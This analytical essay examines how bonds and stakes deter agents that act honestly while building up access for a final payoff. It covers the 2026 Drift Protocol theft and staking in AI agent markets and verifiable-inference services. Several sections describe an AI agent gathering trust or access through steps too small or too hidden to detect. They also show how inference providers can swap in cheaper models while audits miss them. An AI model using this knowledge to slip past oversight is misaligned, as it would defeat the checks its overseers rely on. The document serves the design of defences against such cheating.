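# Patient defection and incremental positioning: can a bond deter a payoff that comes only at the end?

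## How a bond deters, and what changes when the payoff comes last

A bond, also called collateral or a stake, is something of value that an agent (a person, a firm or a piece of software) hands over in advance and loses if it is caught misbehaving. The deposit on a rented bicycle is a bond, because the customer gets it back only if the bicycle is returned undamaged. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) suggests that rental shops rely on deposits partly because they would find it hard to turn away customers who had misused the goods before.

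A bicycle rental shop can easily set a deposit because it knows what a bicycle costs and inspects the bicycle before returning the money. But a customer might return thirty bicycles in perfect order, earn enough trust to be given a key to the storeroom, and empty it one night. Her deposit covers only one bicycle, so losing it would hardly matter to her. A patient defector is an agent that similarly behaves well, or takes steps too small to punish, while it gathers trust, access or territory for one later move that makes the whole effort worthwhile. A bond can deter that move only if someone can estimate the gain when setting the bond and can still take the bond when the gain arrives.

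If the customer wanted the storeroom from the start, her thirty rentals are a campaign, a series of steps taken for one final payoff that arrives only when the last step succeeds. The key is a positional gain because it earns her nothing today but makes a later move more valuable or more likely to succeed. It would have been a ledgered gain if the shop had recorded the key's value when handing it over and raised her deposit to match. The detection probability is the chance that an overseer notices a given act of misconduct in time to respond. Slashing, a term from blockchain systems, means taking all or part of a stake after detecting misconduct.

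### The one-round condition

Suppose one act of misconduct earns G. An overseer detects it with probability p and, on detecting it, takes a share a of the bond B. The agent keeps G either way. Its expected loss is p·a·B, so cheating does not pay as long as

p·a·B ≥ G, which means B ≥ G / (p·a).

This is the one-round condition. (If detection also undoes the gain, the bond can be somewhat smaller, because the agent keeps G only when it escapes detection.) Dickens and colleagues derive the same rule for an employee who forfeits the whole bond when caught shirking. The bond must be at least the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection. In their model, the firm's cheapest policy is then to spend nothing on monitoring and require a very large bond, provided that there is still some small chance of detection without monitoring.

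*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a stake rule for a market in which AI agents with different owners bid for tasks, under rules that software on a blockchain enforces. An agent that wins a task locks up a stake until the system has verified the work. For valuable tasks, three agents do the same work, and the system accepts whatever two of them agree on. Ruan and Zhang assume that an honest agent notices a subtle manipulation half the time, and that each agent has a 12 percent chance of being willing to collude. The probability that at least one honest agent notices is 0.875 if all three are honest and 0.75 if two are. If two collude, they outvote the third, and the probability of detection drops to zero. Weighting these cases by their likelihood gives an overall detection probability of p = 0.805.

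The system takes only a third of the stake on detection, so a = 0.33, and the stake must be 1/(0.805 × 0.33), or about 3.8 times the gain. If a single corrupted task could capture the full value of a $100,000 mission, the required stake is $376,259. Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling that, to about $1.13 million, to allow for errors in p. They assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, and they say the stakes in their prototype are far too low to deter anyone. The smallest stake, 150 units or 38 cents, deters defection only when the gain is below about ten cents.

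The design takes G from the contract. It sorts tasks by the fraction of the mission's value that one corrupted task could capture, from 7.5 percent for low-risk tasks up to 100 percent, and uses that fraction to set the stake. This is reasonable when the mission is what's worth stealing.

### The bond for a whole campaign

The one-round condition is useless for a campaign. If no step earns anything by itself, G is zero at every step, so any bond satisfies the condition, including no bond at all.

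So take the campaign as a whole. It has T steps, and an overseer detects each one with probability q, independently of the others. Detection costs the agent its whole bond and ends the campaign. If all T steps go through, the agent collects V, and nobody can punish it afterwards. The chance of getting through is s = (1 − q)^T. The agent therefore expects to gain s·V and to lose (1 − s)·B, and the campaign does not pay if

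B ≥ V·s / (1 − s).

With fifty steps the condition gives the following.

| Chance of detecting one step (q) | Chance of finishing all 50 (s) | Bond needed | Largest payoff that a $100,000 bond deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 0.08V | $1.2 million |
| 1% | 60.5% | 1.5V | $65,000 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 19.5V | $5,100 |

Between the top row and the bottom row, the overseer's chance of detecting a step falls fiftyfold, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, and the required bond grows more than two hundredfold. The bond deters only through the chance that a step will be detected. At 5 percent, a small bond is enough because the overseer catches almost everyone before the payoff. At 0.1 percent, the bond has to be enormous because nearly everyone reaches the payoff and only the few who are caught lose the bond.

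Cutting the campaign into smaller steps helps a defector when the chance of detection per step falls faster than the size of the step, as it does when an alarm ignores everything below some threshold. If the two fall in proportion, smaller steps make almost no difference. Five hundred steps with a 0.1 percent chance of detection each leave the agent a 61 percent chance of finishing, almost exactly the same as fifty steps at 1 percent, and the bond stays at about 1.5V.

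The condition describes the agent's choice before the first step, but the bond needed to deter it grows as fewer steps remain. When q is 5 percent, a bond of 0.08V is enough at the outset. An agent with ten steps left has a 60 percent chance of finishing, and deterring it requires a bond of 1.5V. With one step left, the required bond is 19V. A bond that deters agents from starting a campaign may therefore fail to deter one that took most of the steps for innocent reasons and then noticed how close it was to the payoff.

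All of these figures are multiples of V, so the bond can't be set if nobody knows V, and a tenfold error in V makes the bond wrong by the same factor. Knowing the average payoff doesn't help much if the agent knows the actual one, since the agents worth worrying about are those for whom V is large. Ledgered gains matter because an overseer who records what each new permission or vote is worth can raise the bond as the agent's position grows, without guessing the total in advance.

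Existing designs for agent markets mostly track something other than the access and trust an agent accumulates. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) caps each agent's economic exposure, defined as the sum of the penalties written into its active contracts. The cap rises with the agent's scores on robustness tests and falls again if nobody retests the agent. The proof that exposure stays bounded covers only these penalties. Access and trust carry no contractual penalty, so they add nothing to the sum, however much the agent could later extract by using them.

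### Relaxing the assumptions

These numbers assume that missing one step tells us nothing about whether the overseer will miss the next. But an overseer who is looking for the wrong kind of thing will miss all fifty. In that extreme case, a single draw determines whether the campaign is detected, so s is 1 − q. The bond then rises from 0.08V to 19V at q = 5 percent, and from 1.5V to 99V at q = 1 percent.

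Ruan and Zhang worry about the same problem among their three checkers, which may share a model and hence its blind spots. If the checkers' judgments are completely correlated, p falls from 0.805 to 0.480 and the required stake rises by 68 percent, to $631,145. They call this not catastrophic, which is true for three checkers, but a long campaign is far more sensitive to correlation. They model partial correlation by assuming that, with some probability, all the draws coincide, and that otherwise they are independent. If that probability is 0.3, the bond for fifty steps at q = 5 percent rises from 0.08V to 0.51V, about six times as much. Dependence can also help the overseer, who does better than the table implies if traces pile up so that the fortieth step makes the first thirty-nine easier to see.

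Leaving out discounting matters less, at least for the agents considered here. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that converts a payoff one period away into its value today, and a patient agent has one near 1. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a payoff fifty steps away is worth about 0.6V at the start, and the 1.5V bond shrinks to 0.93V. The bond figure assumes that the bond earns interest at the agent's own discount rate, so that losing it hurts equally whenever it happens. But 0.99 per step is a steep discount if the steps are quick. For an agent that takes one step a day and discounts at 5 percent a year, discounting over fifty steps reduces the bond by less than 1 percent.

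Then there is the assumption that nobody can punish the agent once it has V. Let r be the chance that the overseer can still take the bond after the end. The condition becomes

B ≥ V·s / (1 − s·(1 − r)).

In the worst row of the table, where q is 0.1 percent, the required bond falls from 19.5V to 6.6V with r = 0.1 and to 1.8V with r = 0.5. If a check just before the payoff catches half of the agents who get that far, and they lose their bonds and don't receive V, the required bond is 0.9V. Rules that delay the last transfer, or that let someone reclaim money already paid out, can therefore help more than a large improvement in monitoring the steps. These rules help only if the final payoff leaves the overseer able to act.

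This analysis also assumes that the overseer takes the whole bond on first detection, but many systems take only part of it and let the agent continue with a smaller stake. It further assumes that detection ends the campaign, which isn't true if the agent can return under a new name.

### Unprofitable steps, invisible steps and honest ones

A campaign can escape the one-round condition in different ways, and what would stop it differs accordingly.

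The steps may be violations that anyone could notice but that earn nothing by themselves. For example, a contractor's software agent that reads files outside its assignment gains nothing from any one file. An overseer who judges each step only by what that step gains sees no reason to act. The campaign condition fits this case well, and with q at a few percent and a V that someone can estimate, the bond is affordable. The overseer has to slash the bond for violations that did no damage.

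The steps may also be violations that nobody can detect. Then q is zero, s is 1, and the bond needed is infinite, so raising the bond only makes honest participation more expensive. Ruan and Zhang say that no finite stake deters an attack that every check in their system misses. Their example is a manipulation that wastes computing resources without changing the output, which passes both the automatic check of the result and the comparison between agents. They leave such attacks to other tools, such as limits on how fast an agent may act.

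The steps may also not be violations at all. The customer with the thirty bicycles did nothing wrong any of the thirty times, so slashing her would be a mistake. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this case. An agent's reputation in the model has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), and both bring it more business. At every point the agent can keep serving honestly, or make one grab for part of the value in its care and start again from a worse position. Only the grab is misconduct, so the campaign condition doesn't apply. The overseer must instead meet the one-round condition for a single act, with a G that has been growing all along. A bond that grows in step with the business in the agent's hands can keep up with G, provided that the agent's eventual gain comes out of that business and not from a source the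 overseer didn't consider.

In practice the patterns mix. An agent may earn access honestly and then use it for small violations that no one is in a position to see, and the right value of q for such a campaign is unknown.

### Bonding employees, and the limit of what anyone can post

Economists worked out most of this for people long before anyone applied it to software. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) considered officials who can take bribes. A government can deter them by paying them enough that losing the job would cost more than the bribe is worth. It can recover the expense by charging them an entrance fee when they take the post. The fee is in effect a bond that officials earn back by staying honest.

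The best-known limit of a bond is that nobody can post more than they own, so threatening a larger forfeit adds no deterrence. Under AgentCity's values for p and a, an agent that stakes everything it owns, say $100,000, finds any gain above about $26,600 worth the risk. In the fifty-step campaign at q = 0.1 percent, the same stake deters only payoffs up to $5,100.

Employers can get round a shortage of cash by holding back pay. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, treat deferred wages as a trust fund that the worker loses if the firm catches her shirking. If shirking is worth v per unit of time and the firm catches it at rate p, the fund must hold at least v/p to keep her working. In their model, an up-front bond holds that much from the first day, but a fund of withheld wages starts empty and takes time to fill because wages cannot fall below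 zero. Suppose shirking is worth a tenth of the wage and a shirker gets caught on average once in five years. Then v/p is half a year's wages, and even a worker who receives no pay has too little at stake for her first six months.

Deferred pay therefore gives a worker little to lose at the start of a career and the most to lose at the end. This timing suits a payoff that comes last, but the amount at stake still depends on the wage and is unrelated to V.

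Employers seldom ask for bonds, and workers' lack of money only partly explains why. Dickens and colleagues point out that if it were the whole explanation, firms would take whatever cash new employees had, or pay them nothing at first, and they rarely do either. They consider three other reasons. First, an employer who holds a large bond is tempted to accuse an honest worker and keep it. Sending forfeited bonds to charity does not solve this, because the employer can still use the threat of forfeiture to extract harder work or lower pay. Second, English and American courts refuse to enforce contract terms that set a penalty much larger than the loss from the breach. Third, people resent punishments out of proportion to the offence, and so do the managers who would have to impose them. Dickens and colleagues suspect that this third reason matters most.

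These objections apply more strongly to campaigns than to ordinary shirking. To deter a campaign at q = 0.1 percent, the overseer must be ready to take 19.5 times the final payoff for a step that harmed nobody, which is close to what those courts call a penalty. False alarms also become expensive. With a bond of that size and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a false alarm per step, an honest agent loses about a tenth of V on average over fifty steps. Tying up the money has a cost too. Ruan and Zhang put it at about $52 for their $376,259 stake, at 5 percent a year, but their mission lasts one day. At the same rate, a bond of 19.5V costs an honest agent nearly V for every year it stays locked.

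### Whose money an AI agent stakes

Pearson points out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that AI agents today cannot legally own assets, so an agent that stakes money is staking someone else's. In AgentCity, the owners supply the collateral, every agent and sub-agent can be traced to a responsible human, and slashing takes that human's money. Baxi adds a rule that makes an agent liable for violations by any agent it delegates a task to, so that liability is not lost along a chain of subcontractors.

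How well the bond deters depends on who is running the campaign. If the owner is running it and using the agent as a tool, the calculations above apply unchanged, because the owner both decides and pays. If the owner is only careless, the bond raises q by giving the owner a reason to watch the agent more closely. But if the agent pursues the final payoff for reasons of its own, the loss falls on the owner, who is a bystander. Pearson calls this gap between who decides and who pays the incidence problem. The bond then affects the agent only if the agent cares about its owner's money, or if the owner notices the campaign and switches the agent off, and an owner who knows no more than the overseer will not notice any sooner.

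Letting agents hold their own property would close part of the gap. Pearson explores the idea and finds that it works only if the agent keeps one identity over time, values money, and keeps its assets where a court can seize them. Even then, liability would deter the agent only up to the value of what a court can take, a limit that the legal scholar Steven Shavell formalised as the judgment-proof problem.

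Drivers face the same limit. Few could pay for a five-car pileup, so the law makes them buy insurance from a company that can. Pearson also considers insurance for AI agents, and notes that it works only if premiums follow risk, which insurers judge largely from past losses. A patient defector causes no losses until its last step, so until then it pays the lowest premium.

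## Drift Protocol: a $1 million deposit before a $285 million theft

Drift is a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain that specialises in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a price. On 1 April 2026, attackers stole about $285 million from it. They had spent six months posing as a trading firm and had deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange. They resemble the bicycle customer who wanted the storeroom from the start, except that they also left a large deposit.

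### From a conference to the theft

According to the account that Drift (2026) published four days after the theft, several people approached Drift's contributors (the developers and others who work on the exchange) at a major crypto conference in autumn 2025. They claimed to represent a quantitative trading firm, one that trades using mathematical models, and to want to do business on Drift. They knew the technology well, and their professional backgrounds checked out. The two sides set up a Telegram group and discussed trading strategies for months, as Drift's contributors would with any such firm.

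Drift took the firm on in December 2025 and January 2026. The group opened a vault, a pool of money that an outside manager trades on the exchange. It filled in a form about its strategy, held several working sessions with contributors and made its deposit. It also helped fix minor issues, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients. Talks continued through February and March, and contributors met the group again at conferences in several countries.

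Throughout this time, the group sent links to software it claimed to be building. One contributor copied a code repository that supposedly contained a web page for the vault. Another installed what the group presented as its wallet app. Drift suspects that one or both gave the attackers access. The attackers tricked two of Drift's five key holders into approving a transfer of administrative control in advance. On 1 April they used that control to withdraw customers' money within minutes. As the theft began, the group deleted its Telegram chats and its software.

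Early reports put the loss at $280 million to $285 million, and Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) later put it at $295.4 million.

### North Korea's part and Drift's own

SEAL 911, a team of security researchers who respond to crypto thefts, made the first detailed attribution. With "medium-high confidence", they linked the attack to the people who had stolen about $50 million from another crypto firm, Radiant Capital, in October 2024. The security company Mandiant had already traced the Radiant theft to UNC4736, a group affiliated with the North Korean state. Money used to stage and test the Drift operation led back to the Radiant attackers, and some of the personas overlapped with known North Korean ones.

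In April, Mandiant held off on attributing the attack because it had not finished examining the devices. In June, Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant had "conclusively attributed" it to a North Korean group, though under a different label, UNC6862. Drift summarized the evidence in one sentence, but Mandiant's conclusion agrees with what two blockchain-tracing companies, TRM Labs and Elliptic, had suggested within days of the theft.

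The people at the conferences were not North Korean. Michael Barnhart, who leads research on state-backed hackers at the security firm DTEX, said in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026) that his contacts close to the investigation thought two of the three front men had not understood what they were getting into. The third probably delivered the malicious code on purpose.

Critics blame Drift as well. Gizmodo (2026) reports that on 27 March, five days before the theft, Drift switched to an approval system that let any two of the five key holders make major changes with no waiting period. Some critics asked why contributors could install an unvetted app on hardware connected to the approval keys. The crypto lawyer Ariel Givner wrote that the case looked like "civil negligence". Crowell & Moring criticize Drift more mildly, pointing out that it had no emergency mechanism to stop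 the withdrawals once they began.

Drift largely conceded the point two weeks later when it announced new safeguards, which include waiting periods for critical changes, dedicated devices for approvals, and an independent check of what each transaction does before anyone signs it. A well-funded state group might have found another way in, but these precautions cost little compared with the sum they protect, and a waiting period would at least have given someone a chance to notice the attack.

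### Where the money went

Almost none of the money has come back. Circle, the company that issues the dollar-pegged token USDC, froze about $3.4 million. The pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT claimed Circle could have frozen far more. According to figures quoted in The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover*, more than $230 million in USDC linked to the theft passed through Circle's transfer service, and Circle had six hours to act. Drift investors have since brought a class action against Circle.

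The thieves converted most of what they stole into about 130,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. They have been laundering it through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' coins to hide where each came from. They sent about 23,000 ether in late July (Stone, *The Drift Hacker Just Moved $61 Million*, 2026) and another 44,510, worth about $109 million, on 20 and 21 October (Whale Alert, *Drift exploit wallets move $109 million in ETH to Tornado Cash*, 2026). By Whale Alert's count, the thieves have mixed a little over half of the ether and still hold about $138 million, although Stone reports estimates of up to $194 million.

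Drift's customers have so far received very little. For each dollar of verified loss, Drift issues a recovery token, a claim on a pool that started with the roughly $3.8 million the thieves left behind. The pool is meant to grow from the exchange's future revenue and from up to $147.5 million that the stablecoin company Tether and other partners have pledged. When claims opened, each token was worth about 1.04 cents, according to Solana Compass' *Drift Protocol*. A customer who had lost $10,000 could take $104 and give up the rest of the claim, or wait, perhaps for years, while the exchange tries to rebuild under the new name Velocity.

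Drift's recovery plan does not mention the group's own deposit, and it is unclear what happened to it. If the money was still in the exchange's shared pool on 1 April, the thieves probably took most of it back along with everyone else's.

### The deposit as a bond

The deposit was working capital, although it looked like a bond. The group could trade with it and presumably withdraw it, and nothing in Drift's account of the theft suggests that Drift could have kept it as a penalty. Apart from any trading losses, the group gave up only the chance to use the money elsewhere. At 5 percent a year, tying up $1 million for three months costs about $12,500.

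If Drift had instead held the $1 million as a forfeitable bond, then by the campaign condition it would have deterred a $285 million theft only if the group's chance of reaching the end undetected was below 1/286, or about 0.35 percent. Over the roughly three months that the deposit was in place, Drift would have needed about a 35 percent chance of catching the group each week. Nothing suggests that its detection rate was close to that. If the group had a one in ten chance of succeeding, the bond would have had to be about $32 million, and at even odds it would have had to be $285 million.

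Guaranteeing that Drift could also seize the bond after a successful theft would barely change the threshold, because $1 million is so small compared with the payoff. The share of the money the thieves can keep after laundering matters more. But even if they expected to keep only a tenth, the $1 million would deter them only if their chance of success was below 3.4 percent.

Drift would also have needed grounds for taking the bond. Most of what the group did was what any trading firm does, so the terms could only have covered the false identities and the malicious software, and Drift detected neither in time. Drift would have had to keep the bond out of its administrators' control, too. Otherwise, the attackers would have gained control of it along with everything else.

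A much larger bond runs into an unusual form of the wealth limit, because the dishonest party here was probably richer than many of the honest ones. The usual worry is that a dishonest agent cannot post enough. Gizmodo cites an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis that North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in 2025, and the Radiant theft alone would have covered fifty deposits of $1 million. A bond of $32 million would probably have driven away honest trading firms before it deterred a state that can pay with the proceeds of its last theft. No bond could have deterred the two front men who apparently did not know there was a plan.

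### How a deposit can help a thief

The deposit at Drift probably raised the theft's chance of success, whereas the calculation so far assumes that a bond leaves that chance unchanged. Contributors took the deposit as a sign of good faith, and Crowell & Moring count it among the things that made the group's later requests seem routine. The money also helped make the group's vault look like a real business, and the vault was the pretext for sending the code repository.

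Let s₀ be the group's chance of success without a deposit and s₁ its chance with one. The extra trust is then worth (s₁ − s₀)·V to the group. Even if the group is certain to lose the whole deposit B, making it is worthwhile when

s₁ − s₀ > B / V.

With a forfeitable deposit of $1 million and a payoff of $285 million, the right-hand side is 0.35 percentage points. The actual deposit cost the group closer to $12,500, so an improvement of about 0.004 percentage points would have been enough.

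Suppose, using invented numbers, that the group had a 2 percent chance of success without the deposit and a 10 percent chance with it. The deposit then raises its expected takings from $5.7 million to $28.5 million. If Drift keeps the deposit whenever the campaign fails, the group's expected loss is $0.9 million. The bond would therefore have raised the campaign's expected net gain to $27.6 million, almost five times what it was without a bond.

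The contributors made an understandable mistake in treating the deposit as evidence of honest intentions. Money at stake is good evidence of honesty if a dishonest firm expects to lose more of it than an honest firm does. A forfeitable bond meets that condition when the exchange catches dishonest firms fairly often. A deposit that either kind of firm can withdraw does not, because both give up the same interest and only the dishonest firm expects to collect $285 million. The deposit showed that the group had $1 million, but very little about what the group was planning.

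It is hard to tell how much the deposit contributed. Drift's statement emphasizes the personal relationships more, and attackers have won similar trust in software projects through unpaid work alone. The group might well have succeeded without depositing anything. But even if the group lost the deposit every time, it would break even if the deposit turned just one failure into a success in every 285 such campaigns.

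### What Drift could have priced

Anyone could have estimated V, at least as an upper limit, to within a factor of two, because Drift's total deposits were public. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reported the day after the theft that Drift's own website showed more than $400 million in deposits. The data service DefiLlama put the total at about $550 million.

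Drift did not know the group's route to that money. As far as Drift could see, the group was a customer with a $1 million vault, and the obvious risk was that it would trade badly. Drift had an Insurance Fund of about $20 million for that kind of risk, which covers losses that bankrupt traders' collateral does not. But the group's positional gain was that a few contributors were willing to open files it sent them. No contract granted this access, so a record of the group's formal permissions would not have shown it, and a bond that grew with the vault would have stayed at around $1 million.

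Drift could instead have started from the value of the keys. Any two of the five controlled the whole exchange, so two key holders' devices were together worth up to $550 million to any thief. Drift later drew much the same lesson and urged other teams to treat every device involved in key holders' approvals as a potential target. But this valuation does not set a bond for any particular trading firm, because many outsiders who send files to contributors have some conceivable route to the keys, and Drift could not demand hundreds of millions of dollars from each.

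The case shows how much protection the keys deserve. Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approving a major change and executing it. This would have protected the exchange without anyone having to suspect the trading firm. If the delay stopped only half of the attackers who reached the approval stage, it would cut their expected takings at that stage by more than $140 million, compared with the $1 million they would lose by forfeiting the deposit. But the delay helps only if someone examines and understands the pending change, and two of Drift's key holders had already approved one they did not understand.

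## AI inference providers: small cheats that erode the stake

An inference provider runs an AI model on its own hardware and charges customers for the answers. A customer who pays for a large model can rarely tell from a single answer whether the provider used it, so a dishonest provider can save money by answering with a cheaper one. Unlike the Drift attackers, a provider that swaps models earns a little on each answer and never needs a large payoff. A bond can also fail to deter these small cheats, because each penalty leaves less of the bond to take for the next.

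EigenAI, a service built on the Ethereum blockchain, uses stakes to discourage providers from cheating. Providers pledge collateral through EigenLayer, which lets people who have already locked up ether to help secure Ethereum pledge the same ether to back other services. Alves, Stephens and colleagues explain in *EigenAI* (2026) that a provider publishes an encrypted record of each query and answer, and anyone can challenge the answer for a fixed period. A committee then runs the query again and compares the outputs byte by byte. If fewer than two-thirds of the committee reproduce the answer exactly, the provider loses some or all of its stake. Small groups also re-run a random sample of queries, and a mismatch can lead to a formal challenge.

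Running every query twice would double the computation, so the service audits only some queries and relies on a stake large enough to deter cheating despite the modest chance of an audit.

### Why a stream of cheats can pay

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that such a stake can be too small even when no single cheat is profitable at the outset. In each round of their model, a provider earns a fee and can save an amount Δ by using a cheaper model. The service audits the round with probability c. If it finds cheating, it takes a share α of whatever stake S the provider still has, and the provider keeps the fee and the saving. In these symbols, the one-round condition is

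c·α·S ≥ Δ.

If cheating saves a quarter of the fee, c is 0.01 and α is 0.2, the condition requires a stake of 125 times the fee. A cheat then saves 0.25 fees and costs an expected 0.01 × 0.2 × 125 = 0.25 fees, so the provider has no reason to try it.

But if the provider cheats anyway and the service catches it, the stake falls to 100 fees. The next cheat still saves 0.25 fees, but the expected penalty is now only 0.20. After ten detections, the stake is down to about 13 fees and the expected penalty is less than 0.03.

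To see whether a provider would start down this path, compare the total savings with the total penalties. With a discount factor of δ per round, a provider that always cheats collects savings worth Δ/(1−δ) today. After t rounds its stake has shrunk on average to S(1−cα)^t, so all its expected penalties together are worth cαS/(1−δ+δcα). The penalties are at least as large as the savings if

c·α·S ≥ Δ·(1 + δcα/(1−δ)).

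With δ = 0.95, the extra term is 0.95 × 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.038. The expected penalty for the first cheat must therefore be 3.8 percent higher than in the one-round condition, which raises the stake from 125 fees to about 130.

Dividing both sides by cα shows why the requirement has no upper limit:

S ≥ Δ/(cα) + Δ·δ/(1−δ).

The first term is the one-round stake, and the second is the present value of all the savings after the first round. The service can never take more than S in total, however often it catches the provider, while the savings continue for as long as the provider stays. As δ approaches 1, the value of those savings grows without limit, so the stake must too.

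| Discount factor per round (δ) | Present value of later savings (fees) | Stake required (fees) | Increase over the one-round stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 130 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 25 | 150 | 20% |
| 0.995 | 50 | 175 | 40% |
| 0.999 | 250 | 375 | 200% |
| 0.9997 | 833 | 958 | 666% |

A service could expel providers whose stake falls below some minimum, but Shang and colleagues find that this barely helps when the minimum is between 1 and 10 percent of the original stake. With a 10 percent minimum, a service that takes a fifth of the remaining stake at each detection has to catch a provider eleven times before expelling it. At a 1 percent audit rate, that takes about 1,100 cheats on average, and the provider can stop cheating after the tenth detection to avoid expulsion.

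### How long providers stay

The size of the gap depends heavily on δ. Shang and colleagues treat one round as a day, so their δ is mainly the chance that a provider is still in the service the next day. They estimate that 0.5 to 1.5 percent of operators leave each day, based on 90 days of exit records from EigenLayer services. Locking up capital costs a further 0.013 to 0.020 percent a day.

They report that these figures give a δ between 0.92 and 0.98, but multiplying them out gives 0.985 to 0.995. This correction makes the problem worse, because the stake in the example above would have to exceed the one-round minimum by 13 to 40 percent rather than 2 to 10 percent.

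Exit rates also describe the average provider, but a provider that joined to cheat can stay for as long as cheating pays. If it discounts the future only at an ordinary interest rate of 5 to 10 percent a year, its daily discount factor δ is above 0.9997, and the required stake is at least 958 fees.

### Three services

Shang and colleagues apply the model to EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS. VeriLLM is a research prototype by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in which providers check one another's work. Sertn AVS comes from the company Inference Labs. According to EigenCloud's *AI Beyond the Black Box*, Sertn's providers submit zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it.

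At δ = 0.95, constant cheating would raise a provider's income by an estimated 5.4 to 8.2 percent at EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9 percent at VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5 percent at Sertn AVS. All three pass the one-round test.

These estimates assume that every provider stakes exactly the one-round minimum. But in the same calibration, actual stakes are 1,000 to 10,000 fees, which is enough to satisfy even the stronger condition at the audit rates, savings and exit rates that Shang and colleagues report.

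The figure for Sertn AVS doesn't follow from their formula, either. With a 0.5 percent audit rate, a 10 percent slash and a saving of 15 to 25 percent of the fee, the formula gives an extra profit of 0.14 to 0.24 percent, about a tenth of what they report. Using the δ implied by the exit rates would raise it to between 0.5 and 2.3 percent.

The services also fit the model only loosely. Alves and colleagues give no numbers for EigenAI's audit rates or slashing fractions, which they leave to a later governance process. According to EigenCloud, which runs EigenAI, the stake behind the service could not yet be slashed when it launched in September 2025. VeriLLM assigns several checkers to every job, and the penalties in its worked example are fixed amounts, so one penalty doesn't make the next one smaller. The mathematics holds for any service that audits at random and penalizes cheating by taking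 a share of the remaining stake, but there is little evidence that these three services are exposed.

The required stake also depends on treating a day as one round, which gives a provider that cheats all day a 1 percent chance of facing an audit. These services actually sample individual queries. If a provider answers 1,000 queries a day with the cheap model and the service audits 1 percent of them, the service is almost certain to catch the provider on the first day. Even if the service slashes at most once a day, the required stake at δ = 0.95 is then only about six days' fees.

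On the other hand, real stakes may deter less than their size suggests. A provider on EigenLayer can use stake that other people have delegated to it, and EigenCloud's *Safety Delays* warns those people that a service may slash it. They then bear some of the penalty, as an owner does when an AI agent stakes the owner's money. If only a tenth of a stake worth 1,000 fees belongs to the provider, it risks 100 fees of its own, which is less than the one-round minimum in the example.

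### Full slashing and false alarms

If the service takes the whole stake at the first detection, the one-round condition is enough, because a provider with no stake left also loses its place in the service. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, full slashing left cheating providers 84 to 87 percent worse off than honest ones. EigenLayer's rules allow full slashing, since EigenCloud lets a service slash up to everything a provider has allocated to it.

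But audits are sometimes wrong. The same model can produce slightly different numbers on different chips, so VeriLLM accepts small deviations. With the thresholds Wang and colleagues chose, their test catches 99.85 percent of cheating but also fails 1.9 percent of honest runs. If a service audited 1 percent of queries with that test and took the whole stake after any failure, an honest provider would lose its stake about once every 5,300 queries.

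EigenAI has much less of this problem because Alves and colleagues made its computation exactly repeatable. They found no mismatches in 10,000 runs on the same type of chip, which suggests a false alarm rate below about 0.03 percent. But this repeatability depends on the hardware. Outputs from two different generations of Nvidia chips never matched, and faulty memory caused mismatches during testing until the team turned on error correction.

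An appeal can protect honest providers from some mistakes. In VeriLLM's worked example, a provider earns 6 units for an accepted answer and loses 2 for a rejected one. It can pay 8 units to have a larger committee check the answer again, and gets the money back if it wins. Appealing makes sense for an honest provider, which expects to win, but not for a dishonest one. The appeal helps more if the first committee was unlucky or corrupt than if the provider's own hardware caused the deviation.

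Full slashing need not take more money from a provider than partial slashing. In the example, the one-round condition requires a stake of 125 fees if the service takes a fifth of it and 25 fees if the service takes all of it, so a detection costs the provider 25 fees either way. Full slashing also expels the provider, and at δ = 0.99 a place in the service is worth 99 future fees, about four times the slash.

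A service could therefore keep the slash partial and expel the provider at the first detection. At δ = 0.95, a stake of 30 fees is then enough. At δ = 0.99, the threat of expulsion deters cheating without any stake. Both figures are too optimistic because they count the whole fee as profit. More patient providers are now easier to deter, because they have more to lose from expulsion. But an honest provider expelled by mistake loses its future fees too, and the threat is weak if an expelled provider can return under a new name.

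A gentler rule would suspend a provider until it restores its full stake. The next cheat would then carry the full penalty, so the one-round condition is enough. An honest provider pays 25 fees for a false alarm and can keep operating.

### Penalties that depend on a provider's record

Shang and colleagues propose a more elaborate design that combines audits based on a provider's history, slashing weighted by its reputation, and slow release of its stake.

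The service keeps a suspicion score for each provider, based on signals such as unusual word statistics, odd response times and disagreement with other providers on the same query. It audits providers with higher scores more often. With the suggested settings, one false signal of maximum strength raises an honest provider's audit rate from 1 to 2 percent, and the increase halves about every 35 rounds. The extra audits hurt an honest provider only if they produce false alarms.

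This works only if cheaper substitutes leave detectable traces. To measure those traces, Shang and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. They used the versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters as the contracted models and paired them with nine cheaper substitutes. Some substitutes were smaller models, and others were compressed copies that store each weight in 4 bits instead of 8. The researchers ran 200 prompts and varied the share of answers that came from the substitute.

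In all nine pairs, occasional cheating produced a disproportionately strong signal. For example, using the compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model for a tenth of the answers gave about 15 percent of the signal from using it for all of them. Substitutes that saved more money were also easier to spot.

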